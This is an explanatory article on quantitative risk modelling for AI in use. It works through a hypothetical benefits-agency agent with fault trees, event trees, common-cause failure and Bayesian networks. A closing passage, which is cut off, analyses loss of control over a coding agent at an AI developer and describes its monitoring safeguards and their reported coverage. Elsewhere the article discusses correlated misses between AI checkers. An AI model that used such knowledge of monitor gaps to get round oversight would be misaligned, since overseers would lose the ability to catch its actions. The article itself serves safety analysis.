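# Sociotechnical risk modelling for AI governance: system reliability, human oversight and incident response

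## The system being modelled and the parts of its risk

Sociotechnical risk modelling means estimating how often an AI system will cause serious harm in the organisation that uses it, and which change would reduce that harm most. A sociotechnical system is an AI system together with the people, rules, tools and organisations that use and oversee it. A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, often with a probability for each step. Engineers have made such models of nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. Models of AI in use are newer, and they have to draw on psychology, emergency planning and law as well as software tests, because there are usually people who could stop an AI system's mistake before it harms someone.

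### A benefits agency with an AI agent

A hypothetical public agency pays unemployment benefit and uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text, to handle new claims. The agent reads the application, looks up the claimant's earnings in a government database, decides whether the claimant qualifies and for how much, writes the letter and orders the payment. It settles most claims alone. The rest go to a staff reviewer, who can change the decision before the letter is sent. The escalation rate is the share of the agent's decisions that go to a reviewer. A separate response team monitors complaints and payment totals. It can halt the agent, return claims to caseworkers, reverse payments made in error and issue any that were wrongly withheld.

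The set-up is invented, but systems like it appear in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the EU's AI Act. One system analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and in what amount, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. Another generates the decision itself. Both count as high-risk under the Act.

Suppose a large payroll company changes the layout of the earnings records it files. The agent starts counting one month's wages twice, overestimates claimants' earnings, and refuses people who qualify. The harm could be prevented at three points. The agent might read the new layout correctly, or at least flag the totals as odd. If it doesn't, a reviewer might catch the wrong refusals before the letters go out. If the letters do go out, the response team might notice complaints rising, stop the agent and pay people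 before their rent is due.

Research agendas for AI safety have tended to treat incident response as an afterthought. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) partly corrects this. It adds societal resilience to the three areas of the earlier agenda (risk assessment, development and control), on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

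A test of the AI model measures only the agent's own work. The developer can run the model on thousands of old claims and count the errors. This count is useful, but it does not show whether a reviewer at the end of a long shift would notice a wrong refusal, or how many days would pass between the first bad letter and the halt. It is an incomplete measure even of the agent's work, because the old claims all have the old layout.

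Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on the history of industrial disasters to argue that good model scores are necessary but do not establish that an AI system is safe. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They use "AI system" to mean the whole arrangement in use, including data pipelines, user interfaces, procurement, approval processes, staff incentives, and even political and economic forces. In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the aircraft had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

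Kroll and colleagues also hold that accidents can happen while every component meets its specification. Suppose the agency's agent meets its accuracy target and refers every low-confidence claim to reviewers, who decide all of those claims correctly. The double-counted wages still produce refusals with high confidence scores, so those refusals never reach a reviewer. The weakness is in the rule for referring claims, and neither testing the agent on old claims nor testing the reviewers on the claims they receive would reveal it.

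There are still reasons to concentrate on the model. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, gives two, although it argues for the opposite approach. A fix at the training or release stage can protect against many later uses at once, and some outputs, such as fake sexual images of real people, do harm simply by existing. The essay advises starting from the harm in a particular use and working back to the conditions that produce it. That seems right for a case like the agency's, because a refusal of benefit hurts someone only when the agency acts on it, so most of the chances to prevent the harm lie outside the model. But a developer who repairs the double counting also repairs it for every other agency that bought the same agent.

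With so broad a view, it is hard to decide what to leave out of the model, and nobody can put a useful probability on political and economic forces in general. A modeller of the agency would probably include the agent, its data, the reviewers, the response team and whatever the agency's managers can change, such as staffing and deadlines, and would take the level of unemployment as given. Another modeller could draw the boundary elsewhere and get a different answer, which is a reason to write the boundary down.

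### Risk, hazard, failure, incident, harm

The standard definition of risk comes from two nuclear engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still works with them, and the NRC's *Risk*, a glossary entry, defines the word as the combined answer to the three. Written out, the answer is a list. Each row has a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$, and the risk $R$ is the whole list:

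$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

For the agency, one row might list a scenario in which the payroll layout changes and wrong refusals continue for three weeks, with its probability for the coming year and the number of households left without income. Another row might cover a batch of double payments.

Kaplan and Garrick object to shortening this list to "probability times consequence", as many people do, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Frequent wrong letters that staff correct within days could do the same average harm as a once-in-a-decade failure that cuts off a whole region in December. The agency would need to prepare quite differently for the two, and only the full list distinguishes them.

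They also distinguish two things that are both called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the share of last month's decisions that were wrong. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which can apply to an event that has never happened, such as next year's change of layout. They conclude that a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, since probability is the tool for handling that shortage. Much of the argument over AI risk estimates is about whether to accept this conclusion.

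The list of scenarios never ends, so the worst one may be missing. Kaplan and Garrick accept this objection and add a row for all unlisted scenarios, whose probability the analyst estimates partly from the fact that none of them has happened so far. They add that the alternatives to a project have unlisted scenarios too. This answer is reasonable for a reactor design with decades of service but weak for an AI agent deployed for three months, because its unlisted scenarios have had so little time to occur. Kroll and colleagues raise the related worry that, in practice, organisations multiply together small failure probabilities, sometimes taken on the manufacturer's word, get a tiny number and stop thinking about the danger.

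A *hazard* is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the liner Queen Elizabeth, but the risk of crossing is large in the rowboat and small in the liner because of the liner's safeguards. Safeguards can reduce a risk but never eliminate it. At the agency, the hazard is an agent that has power over people's income and depends on records whose layout outsiders can change.

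A *failure* occurs when some part of the system does not do what the job requires. For example, the agent might refuse a claimant who qualifies, a reviewer might approve the refusal, or the response team might overlook a jump in complaints. An *incident* begins when a failure gets past the checks and affects someone, in this case when the wrong letters arrive. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as a mistake that a reviewer spots before the letters go out. *Harm* is the resulting damage, such as missed rent, debt or eviction. An incident may cause little harm. If the money arrives two days late with an apology, most claimants will be all right.

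Authors use the terms "hazard" and "harm" differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, for instance, defines a hazard as the possibility of future harm and a harm as a negative impact that has already occurred. It criticises organisations for working on hazards one component at a time and never checking whether harm has gone down. As an analogy, it cites the $14.5 billion flood-control system built after Hurricane Katrina, which dealt with the levees, although hollowed-out public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

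### Control, oversight and Article 14

Regulations and company policies tend to use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) propose separating the two. Control consists of operational measures that act before or while the system runs and aim to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives to avoid future ones. When oversight prevents a failure, it does so by triggering a control.

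On this division, control includes a cap on the size of any single payment, a reviewer who must approve a refusal before the letter goes out, and the switch that halts the agent. Oversight includes an audit of last month's decisions, appeals by claimants, and the reversal of mistaken payments. Manheim and Homewood point out that after-the-fact remedies work only to the extent that the damage can be undone. Banks can reverse some fraudulent transactions, so late detection may be good enough in those cases. Mistakes in benefits are harder to undo. Back payment does not restore a lost tenancy, and reclaiming an overpayment from someone who has already spent it on food harms them again.

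Whether a person's work counts as oversight or control also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality check at the end. The inspector oversees the system if it consists of the production line alone, but is part of its control if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of boundary to management, but want the purpose of the check, and how it achieves that purpose, put in writing.

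This is why having "a human in the loop" is weak evidence that oversight works. Some organisations include a person only to meet a formal requirement, and give them neither the time nor the authority to disagree. Manheim and Homewood want organisations to explain which risk the person addresses, how they would detect a failure, whether they could act in time, and how the arrangement itself might fail. This explanation can stop being valid when circumstances change. For example, supervision of a self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take the wheel, which is no longer possible if the car carries only children.

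In most law and research on reviewers, *human oversight* means people monitoring an AI system with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. This sense is wider than Manheim and Homewood's and includes some of what they call control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight by the same two activities, monitoring and intervening, and judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They distinguish the people who do the task with the AI from the people who oversee it, and they expect oversight on more than one timescale. At the agency, a reviewer corrects a single claim, an analyst studies a month of refusals and has the agent retrained, and a compliance officer checks that the agency is meeting its legal duties. The analyst is most likely to find the confident errors that never reach a reviewer.

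In the EU, human oversight is a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of the AI Act's main provision. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Some the provider builds in; others it specifies for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to

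- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The agency would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell claimants that it uses the agent, suspend the agent if it finds a risk as defined in the Act, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. These duties do not bind the agency yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's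 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules for uses such as public benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *AI Act update* (2026), from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities.

Article 14 sets no ceiling on the miss rate, the share of harmful AI actions that a reviewer or monitor lets through. An agency could train its reviewers about automation bias and install the stop button, and still not know whether they catch most of the agent's errors or hardly any. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Article 14 duty falls mainly on providers, and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but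 can do little about an agency that expects a decision every two minutes.

### What an estimate is for

An estimate is relevant to governance if a different number would change somebody's decision. The agency's managers must first decide whether to deploy the agent at all. Kaplan and Garrick remark that people can never avoid risk, only choose between risks. Here the alternative is the caseworkers the agent would replace, who also make mistakes and keep people waiting, so the agent's error rate alone is not enough to make this decision.

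The managers also have to decide on staffing. They need to know what another ten reviewers would prevent, and whether the same money would do more good on a response team that works at weekends. This requires estimates of how the miss rate changes with workload and how harm grows with response time, the time from the start of a failure to its containment. The rule for halting the system depends on similar knowledge. Every claim waits for a human during a halt, so the agency has to weigh false alarms against late ones, and it should set the trigger before a serious failure occurs.

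Lawmakers make this choice for every agency at once. They could require a minimum number of reviewers, a maximum response time, or a demonstrated miss rate, and let each agency decide how to meet the requirement. The NRC describes its approach as risk-informed and performance-based. It considers how likely an event is and what performance it needs to see, as well as what can go wrong and with what consequences. To copy this approach, an AI regulator would need evidence about reviewers and response teams as well as models.

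That evidence comes from different sources for each part of the system. Reliability tests and the risk reports that developers publish cover the agent's own work. The tests put an AI system through many tasks and count the failures. Evidence about the reviewers comes from experiments and field studies in which people check AI outputs that contain known errors, and simulations can extend those results to workloads that nobody has tried. Exercises show how long a response team takes to detect a failure, decide what to do and stop it. Incident reports give the times from real emergencies, usually those that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

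The connections between the parts, where the confident errors slipped through, are harder to observe. Analysts can look for weaknesses in them before anything goes wrong by doing a hazard analysis of the whole organisation, and incident reports sometimes reveal them afterwards. Where no data exist, specialists can estimate probabilities through a structured procedure. Fault trees and event trees then combine the probabilities into an estimate for the whole agency.

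## Fault trees, event trees and a worked risk calculation

Engineers call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They break a rare accident into more ordinary failures, estimate how likely each is, and combine the estimates into a probability for the accident. According to the NRC, the first full-scope use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, which estimated the risk of a major accident at an American nuclear power plant.

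### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power in the United States, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but it had no record of meltdowns from which to calculate a rate. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, proposed to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who met Rasmussen in March 1972, found the plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to try it yet.

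NASA and aircraft manufacturers had already developed fault trees that reactor engineers could use. Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC improved the method over three years, at a cost of $3 million, but they still had little data. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the study's executive summary nevertheless presented very low accident probabilities so confidently that it hid how uncertain they were. Outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC accepted their findings and disavowed the summary.

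Two months later, in 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. The study had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the accident involved both. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important for reviewing licences and for deciding what to research and inspect.

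So the study was better at finding where reactors were weak than at estimating how often they would melt down. The same is probably true of a risk model for an AI agent, at least while data are scarce.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The failures at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't break down any further, are called basic events. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does.

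Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, give a small example from an oil and gas pipeline. Corrosion, the top event, requires water AND an acid medium, and the acid medium can be hydrogen sulphide OR oxygen OR carbon dioxide. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This fault tree has three, each pairing water with one of the gases. Water appears in all three, so keeping the pipe dry prevents this kind of corrosion whichever gas is present.

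If the events below a gate are independent, the probabilities are easy to combine. For two events with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{AND}) = p_1 p_2, \qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

For the benefits agency, the top event could be that a household goes without income because of a wrong refusal. An AND gate below it joins three failures: the agent refuses someone who qualifies, the refusal gets past the review stage, and the response comes too late. The last two each need an OR gate. A refusal can get past review because it never reaches a reviewer or because the reviewer approves it. The response can be late because the team is slow to notice, slow to decide, or slow to stop the agent and pay people. This gives six minimal cut sets (one agent failure, times two review failures, times three response failures), each with three basic events.

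The tree makes the system look safer than it is if the three failures share a cause. When the payroll company changes its layout, the change produces both the wrong refusal and the high confidence score that keeps the refusal away from reviewers. A corrected tree would show the new layout under both branches, and the shortest cut sets would then have two events, the new layout and a slow response. If the response team's alarm relied on the same earnings totals, the new layout would be a cut set by itself.

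### An event tree for the agency

An event tree works forward from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard succeeds. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how likely that path is.

Suppose the agency's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and one in 1,000 is a harmful error. That makes 100 harmful errors. The review stage misses 20% of them, so 20 go out as letters. For 25% of those 20, the response comes too late to prevent serious harm:

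$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.20 \times 0.25 = 5 \text{ harms a year}$$

Of the other 95 errors, reviewers correct 80 and the response team corrects 15 in time. All these rates are invented. The 20% of errors that reviewers don't correct has to include those that never reached a reviewer, so the figure is optimistic for an agency whose agent settles most claims alone.

Because the result is a product, halving any one of the three rates halves the harm. The managers also need to know what each improvement would cost before they can use the calculation to choose between buying a better agent, hiring reviewers and strengthening the response team.

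The figure of five is an average, and the 25% may not hold if the errors arrive unevenly. The response team would probably cope much better with two errors a week than with a thousand in one month, caused by a change of layout after nine quiet years.

### When the errors are the hard ones

Multiplying along a path is always valid if each probability takes account of what has already happened on that path. With $E$ for a harmful error, $M$ for a miss by the review stage and $L$ for a late response:

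$$P(\text{harm}) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E) \times P(L \mid E, M)$$

The last factor is the probability of a late response *given* that the agent made an error and the review stage missed it, but an analyst is likely to have rates that were measured separately. The agency might have found its 20% by planting mistakes in a sample of claims, and its 25% by running a drill with an obvious fault. Using those numbers in the formula assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as the ones in the test and the drill.

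A capable agent gets the easy claims right. Its remaining errors may well be harder to catch, because the wrong totals look plausible. Suppose that reviewers miss 60% of these errors, and that the response is late for 50% of the ones they miss because no obvious pattern of complaints follows.

| | Rates from the test and drill | Rates for the hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors a year | 100 | 100 |
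| Missed at review | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| Response too late | 5 (25%) | 30 (50%) |

The harm is six times as large, although the agent is as accurate as before. Halving the share that reviewers miss would now prevent 15 harms a year instead of 2.5, so the case for funding better review is also six times as strong.

This is an example of dependent failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent, often because they share a cause. Here the shared cause is the difficulty of the case. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a model grows, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related and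 a model with ten parameters has 45.

### Adding a second reviewer

The agency's managers might respond by having two people check every refusal. If each misses 10% of harmful errors and their misses are independent, 1% of these errors get past both. But the two reviewers had the same training, read the same summary on the same screen, and are tired at the same time of day, so the share that both miss is probably higher than 1%.

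Engineers have a simple correction for this, called the beta factor. They assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes the other component fail too, and that the remaining failures are independent. With a miss rate $p$ for each reviewer:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, this is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.08^2 = 0.0264$, or about 2.6%. The shared cause contributes 2 percentage points and independent failures contribute 0.64. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, likewise notes that when two protective barriers are each reliable by themselves, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures.

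How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose again that there are 100 harmful errors a year and that the response is late for 25% of those that get past review. One reviewer who misses 10% leaves 2.5 harms a year. A second reviewer reduces this to 0.25 if the misses are independent and to 0.66 if $\beta$ is 0.2. The second reviewer prevents about two harms a year in both cases, so the staffing decision hardly changes. But if $\beta$ is 0.2 and the agency publishes 0.25 as its remaining risk, it understates that risk by a factor of more than 2.5.

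The value of $\beta$ is the weak point of this calculation. In industries such as railways and nuclear power, engineers often estimate it from a checklist about how similar two components are in design and operation. Common-cause modelling is as old as PRA. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline to the Reactor Safety Study. We have no comparable experience with AI checkers or the people who work beside them, and 0.2 may be too low. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, which implies a $\beta$ of nearly 0.5.

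Building or training the checkers separately also does not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Checks that work in different ways are more useful than checks that are only separate. The LHC paper recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. At the agency, the second reviewer could work from the claimant's payslips without seeing the agent's summary. This would take longer, but the new payroll layout could not mislead both reviewers in the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the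 same reasoning to safety techniques for AI models. Developers combine several techniques because none is dependable enough alone, but the combination adds less protection than it seems to if the techniques fail in the same circumstances.

### A person and an AI as two checks on each other

Some researchers multiply miss rates to argue that a mediocre AI system can make work safer. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's creators concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70%. Radpour objects that nobody should judge the model alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, a hazard escapes only when both miss it, which happens $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the time. A tired researcher on a night shift who notices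 only half the hazards would gain even more from the assistant, since the share that escapes would fall from 50% to 15%.

As Radpour says, the argument depends on weakly correlated errors. The reason to expect this weak correlation is that people miss hazards through fatigue, narrow attention and habit, while a language model doesn't get tired or become used to a dangerous routine. Radpour also cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. That result shows a benefit from doctors and AI working together, but the benefit could be that large even if their errors weren't independent.

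Radpour's numbers can be used to test the assumption. The AI assistant misses 30% of hazards, so the share that escapes detection is 30% multiplied by the fraction of those hazards that the researcher also misses. If that fraction is 20%, then 6% of all hazards escape, as in Radpour's table. The fraction might be 50% if the hazards the assistant misses are also hard for people to spot, or if researchers become less careful when it raises no alarm. Then 15% of hazards would escape, compared with 20% for the researcher working alone. If the fraction reaches two thirds, 20% escape and the assistant is no longer useful.

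The calculation also assumes that people act on every correct warning. If the errors are independent but the researcher ignores a quarter of the warnings about hazards they had overlooked, 9.5% of hazards escape instead of 6%.

For a laboratory assistant, Radpour's conclusion holds even with considerable correlation, although the benefit shrinks. Radpour has the person do the work and the AI check it, and identifies uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs as the most dangerous situation. The benefits agency's reviewers, by contrast, are much closer to that situation because they start from a decision the agent has already made, with a plausible total and a finished letter. Multiplying the agent's error rate by the same reviewers' miss rate on paper claims would probably give far too low a rate of undetected errors.

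### Bayesian networks

Fault trees and event trees can handle a shared cause, but the analyst has to add it everywhere it matters. A Bayesian network, which is designed to handle shared causes, is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each item has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised these networks, and people have since used them for medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis.

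The agency's network could include an item for whether an error is hard, with arrows to "missed at review" and "response too late". Suppose 20 of the year's 100 harmful errors are hard and 80 are ordinary, and each group has the rates given in the table above. The hard errors cause $20 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 6$ harms and the ordinary ones cause $80 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 4$, for a total of 10. An analyst who knew only the averages over all 100 errors (28% missed, 30% with a late response) would calculate $100 \times 0.28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$.

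The network can also revise its probabilities when evidence arrives. Of the 28 errors that reviewers miss, 12 are hard, so the probability that an error is hard rises from 20% to 43% once reviewers have missed it. The probability of a late response to that error rises from 30% to 36%. A response team could use these revised probabilities to decide which complaints to investigate first.

The tables grow quickly as causes are added. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Where no data exist, specialists have to supply most of them. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at the workshop doubted whether more detail was worthwhile with such sparse data, because it can give a false sense of accuracy.

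Feedback loops are a more basic difficulty. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form loops, but causes and effects in organisations often do. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake may start to check less carefully, so they find even fewer and trust the agent more. A halt sends every claim to the staff, who then hurry and make mistakes, which leads to more complaints and perhaps a longer halt. One workaround is to copy the network for each week and let this week's workload affect next week's misses. Jackson and colleagues consider such extensions feasible but warn that they add many more parameters and much more uncertainty.

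### Failures that nobody listed

A fault tree contains only the failures its author thought of. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical PRA is a poor fit for AI because it assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, whereas language models work in open-ended settings, reason in ways people can't inspect, and can produce errors that don't look like errors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that a neural network, unlike a power grid, doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with each new release, and a system that pursues a goal may fail in ways its designers never considered.

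Wisakanto and colleagues propose sampling the possible hazards systematically, because they accept that a complete list is impossible. Their framework, PRA for AI, uses four categories of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its affordances (the inputs, tools and access that let it act), and the areas of life it can affect. Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest plausible level for the system while holding everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from incompetence and also from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted. Then they consider aspects in pairs, because access to a payment system, for example, may be harmless unless the agent can also write convincing letters.

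For each serious hazard, the assessors describe a pathway from the system to the harm. A pathway has six elements, which for the agency might be:

- a source aspect, the agent's access to the earnings database
- a first hazard, earnings totals that are wrong but look normal
- intermediate steps, in which refusals go out without review
- propagation, as small errors accumulate and spread to other agencies that use the same agent
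- a final hazard, the failure of benefit payments across a region
- the area of life affected, people's economic security.

Assessors can follow a pathway forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The bands are crude but can still distinguish between results. If they were divided at 1, 10 and 100 harms a year, the agency's two results, 5 and 30, would fall into different bands.

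Sampling is a reasonable reply to the charge that PRA requires a complete list, and the Reactor Safety Study similarly had to rely on imagined routes to an accident its team had never seen. But sampling doesn't reveal how much has been missed. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound is useful for comparing two safeguards, but an agency can't use it to show that its agent is safe enough.

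The agency's own event tree avoids part of the problem because it divides the harm by stage. A wrong refusal, whatever its cause, does serious damage only if it gets past review and outlasts the response, so the tree has no missing branch for unforeseen causes. The rates could still be wrong, because staff measured them on kinds of error that somebody had already thought of, and staff are most likely to miss unfamiliar errors.

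### The closest published models

There seems to be no published model that combines measured values for an AI system's reliability, its human oversight and the response to its failures in a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, come closest. Their formula for the expected loss from a decision has three factors, which in simpler notation are:

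$$\text{expected loss} = p_F \times p_H(A) \times s$$

Here $p_F$ is the chance that the AI system fails, $p_H(A)$ is the chance that a failure leads to harm when the level of automation is $A$ (from 0 to 1), and $s$ is the average loss when harm occurs. The level of automation is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. The probability $p_H(A)$ therefore covers both oversight and response.

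Srivastava and Sah's worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with some technical failure in 3% of them. If the process is almost fully automatic, 85% of the failures take effect, which gives 25.5 incidents a month. If people review the larger loans, 15% take effect, which gives 4.5 incidents. At $50,000 an incident, review saves $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000. Srivastava and Sah assumed all of the inputs, including that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If reviewers instead missed 60%, the miss rate for the agency's hard errors, there would be 18 incidents a month and the saving would fall to $375,000.

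They also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. From this one loss and an assumed maximum of $500 million, they infer that the update had a 98% chance of failing, but a single accident is far too little evidence for that estimate. They estimate that tighter oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Yet they conclude that the firm should have shifted spending from software accuracy to deployment controls. That might be right if oversight was much cheaper, but they don't compare the costs.

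The formula also does not account for incident response as fully as the agency needs. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm is certain once a faulty output takes effect, which lets them link harm to things an organisation can measure. The assumption is roughly true of a bad trade, but a wrong refusal takes effect when the letter arrives, and the agency may still have two weeks to pay the claimant before the rent is due. Its calculation therefore needs a separate factor for whether the error is corrected in that time.

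Jackson and colleagues describe another related method, by Murray and others, that estimates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and does use test results. Specialists judge what an AI model's benchmark scores imply for each step of an attack. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the risk model many times, with inputs drawn at random from their possible values, to give a range for the annual damage. The people in the risk model are mainly attackers and their targets, so it provides little information about an organisation's reviewers or response team.

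Srivastava and Sah leave testing their model to later work, which they estimate would require more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and a count of the deployments in which those incidents happened. They also want organisations to log failures that people catch before the failures take effect. A single agency could begin with that log. If it recorded every harmful error that reviewers corrected and every one that came to light later, along with the type of error and the date it was fixed, it could start to estimate the conditional rates for its own event tree.

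## Hazard analysis of the whole organisation

A log of caught and missed errors would let the agency estimate rates for the branches of its event tree, but somebody has to draw the branches first. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers often do it part by part, asking how each part might break. Systems-safety engineers study the organisation as a whole, examining who can give orders to whom, what those people know at the time, and how long an order takes to have any effect.

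### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. An automatic collision-avoidance system had told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction* list the earlier warnings. A year before, the same kind of conflict had brought two Japanese airliners within 300 feet of each other, and the evasive manoeuvres injured about 100 people. Japan called for changes, but the International Civil Aviation Organization did not act until after Überlingen. The pilots' guide to the avoidance system was ambiguous about which instruction took precedence, and the flight manual for one of the aircraft contradicted itself.

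The collision-avoidance system worked on both aircraft. The weakness was in the rules for choosing between two instructions, and testing the equipment would not have revealed it. In the *STPA Handbook*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson attributes such accidents to unsafe interactions between components.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Leveson's co-author John Thomas accepts that traditional techniques such as fault trees have reduced accidents caused by component failures, but argues that they overlook flawed requirements, software errors and bad interactions. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add that fault trees and event trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

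This criticism applies better to how people use fault trees than to the trees themselves. The agency's corrected tree included the new payroll layout under both branches, although nothing had broken. But the analyst could draw that tree only after learning how the layout affected the confidence scores. Systems-safety methods consist largely of prompts for finding such effects.

Their supporters also disagree with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that problems spread before operators understand them. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) credits Perrow with identifying what makes these systems risky but rejects his conclusion, because engineers can often remove a hazard through design. For example, the agency could loosen the coupling by holding every refusal letter for two days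 before posting it.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues apply three systems-safety methods to a generic frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They look for ways the company could lose control of the agent, meaning that people could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm. The stakes differ from those at the benefits agency because this agent can change the company's own software, potentially including the tools that train and evaluate AI models.

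The company's safeguards combine measures from legislation and from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so no real company has exactly this set. An AI monitor reads the agent's sessions, a filter passes on the suspicious ones, and a small team examines a minority in depth. Staff review code before it is merged into the shared codebase.

Published figures on this arrangement are patchy. OpenAI has reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, that review takes about 30 minutes, and that the process produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months. Anthropic has described human review of about 30 summaries a week.

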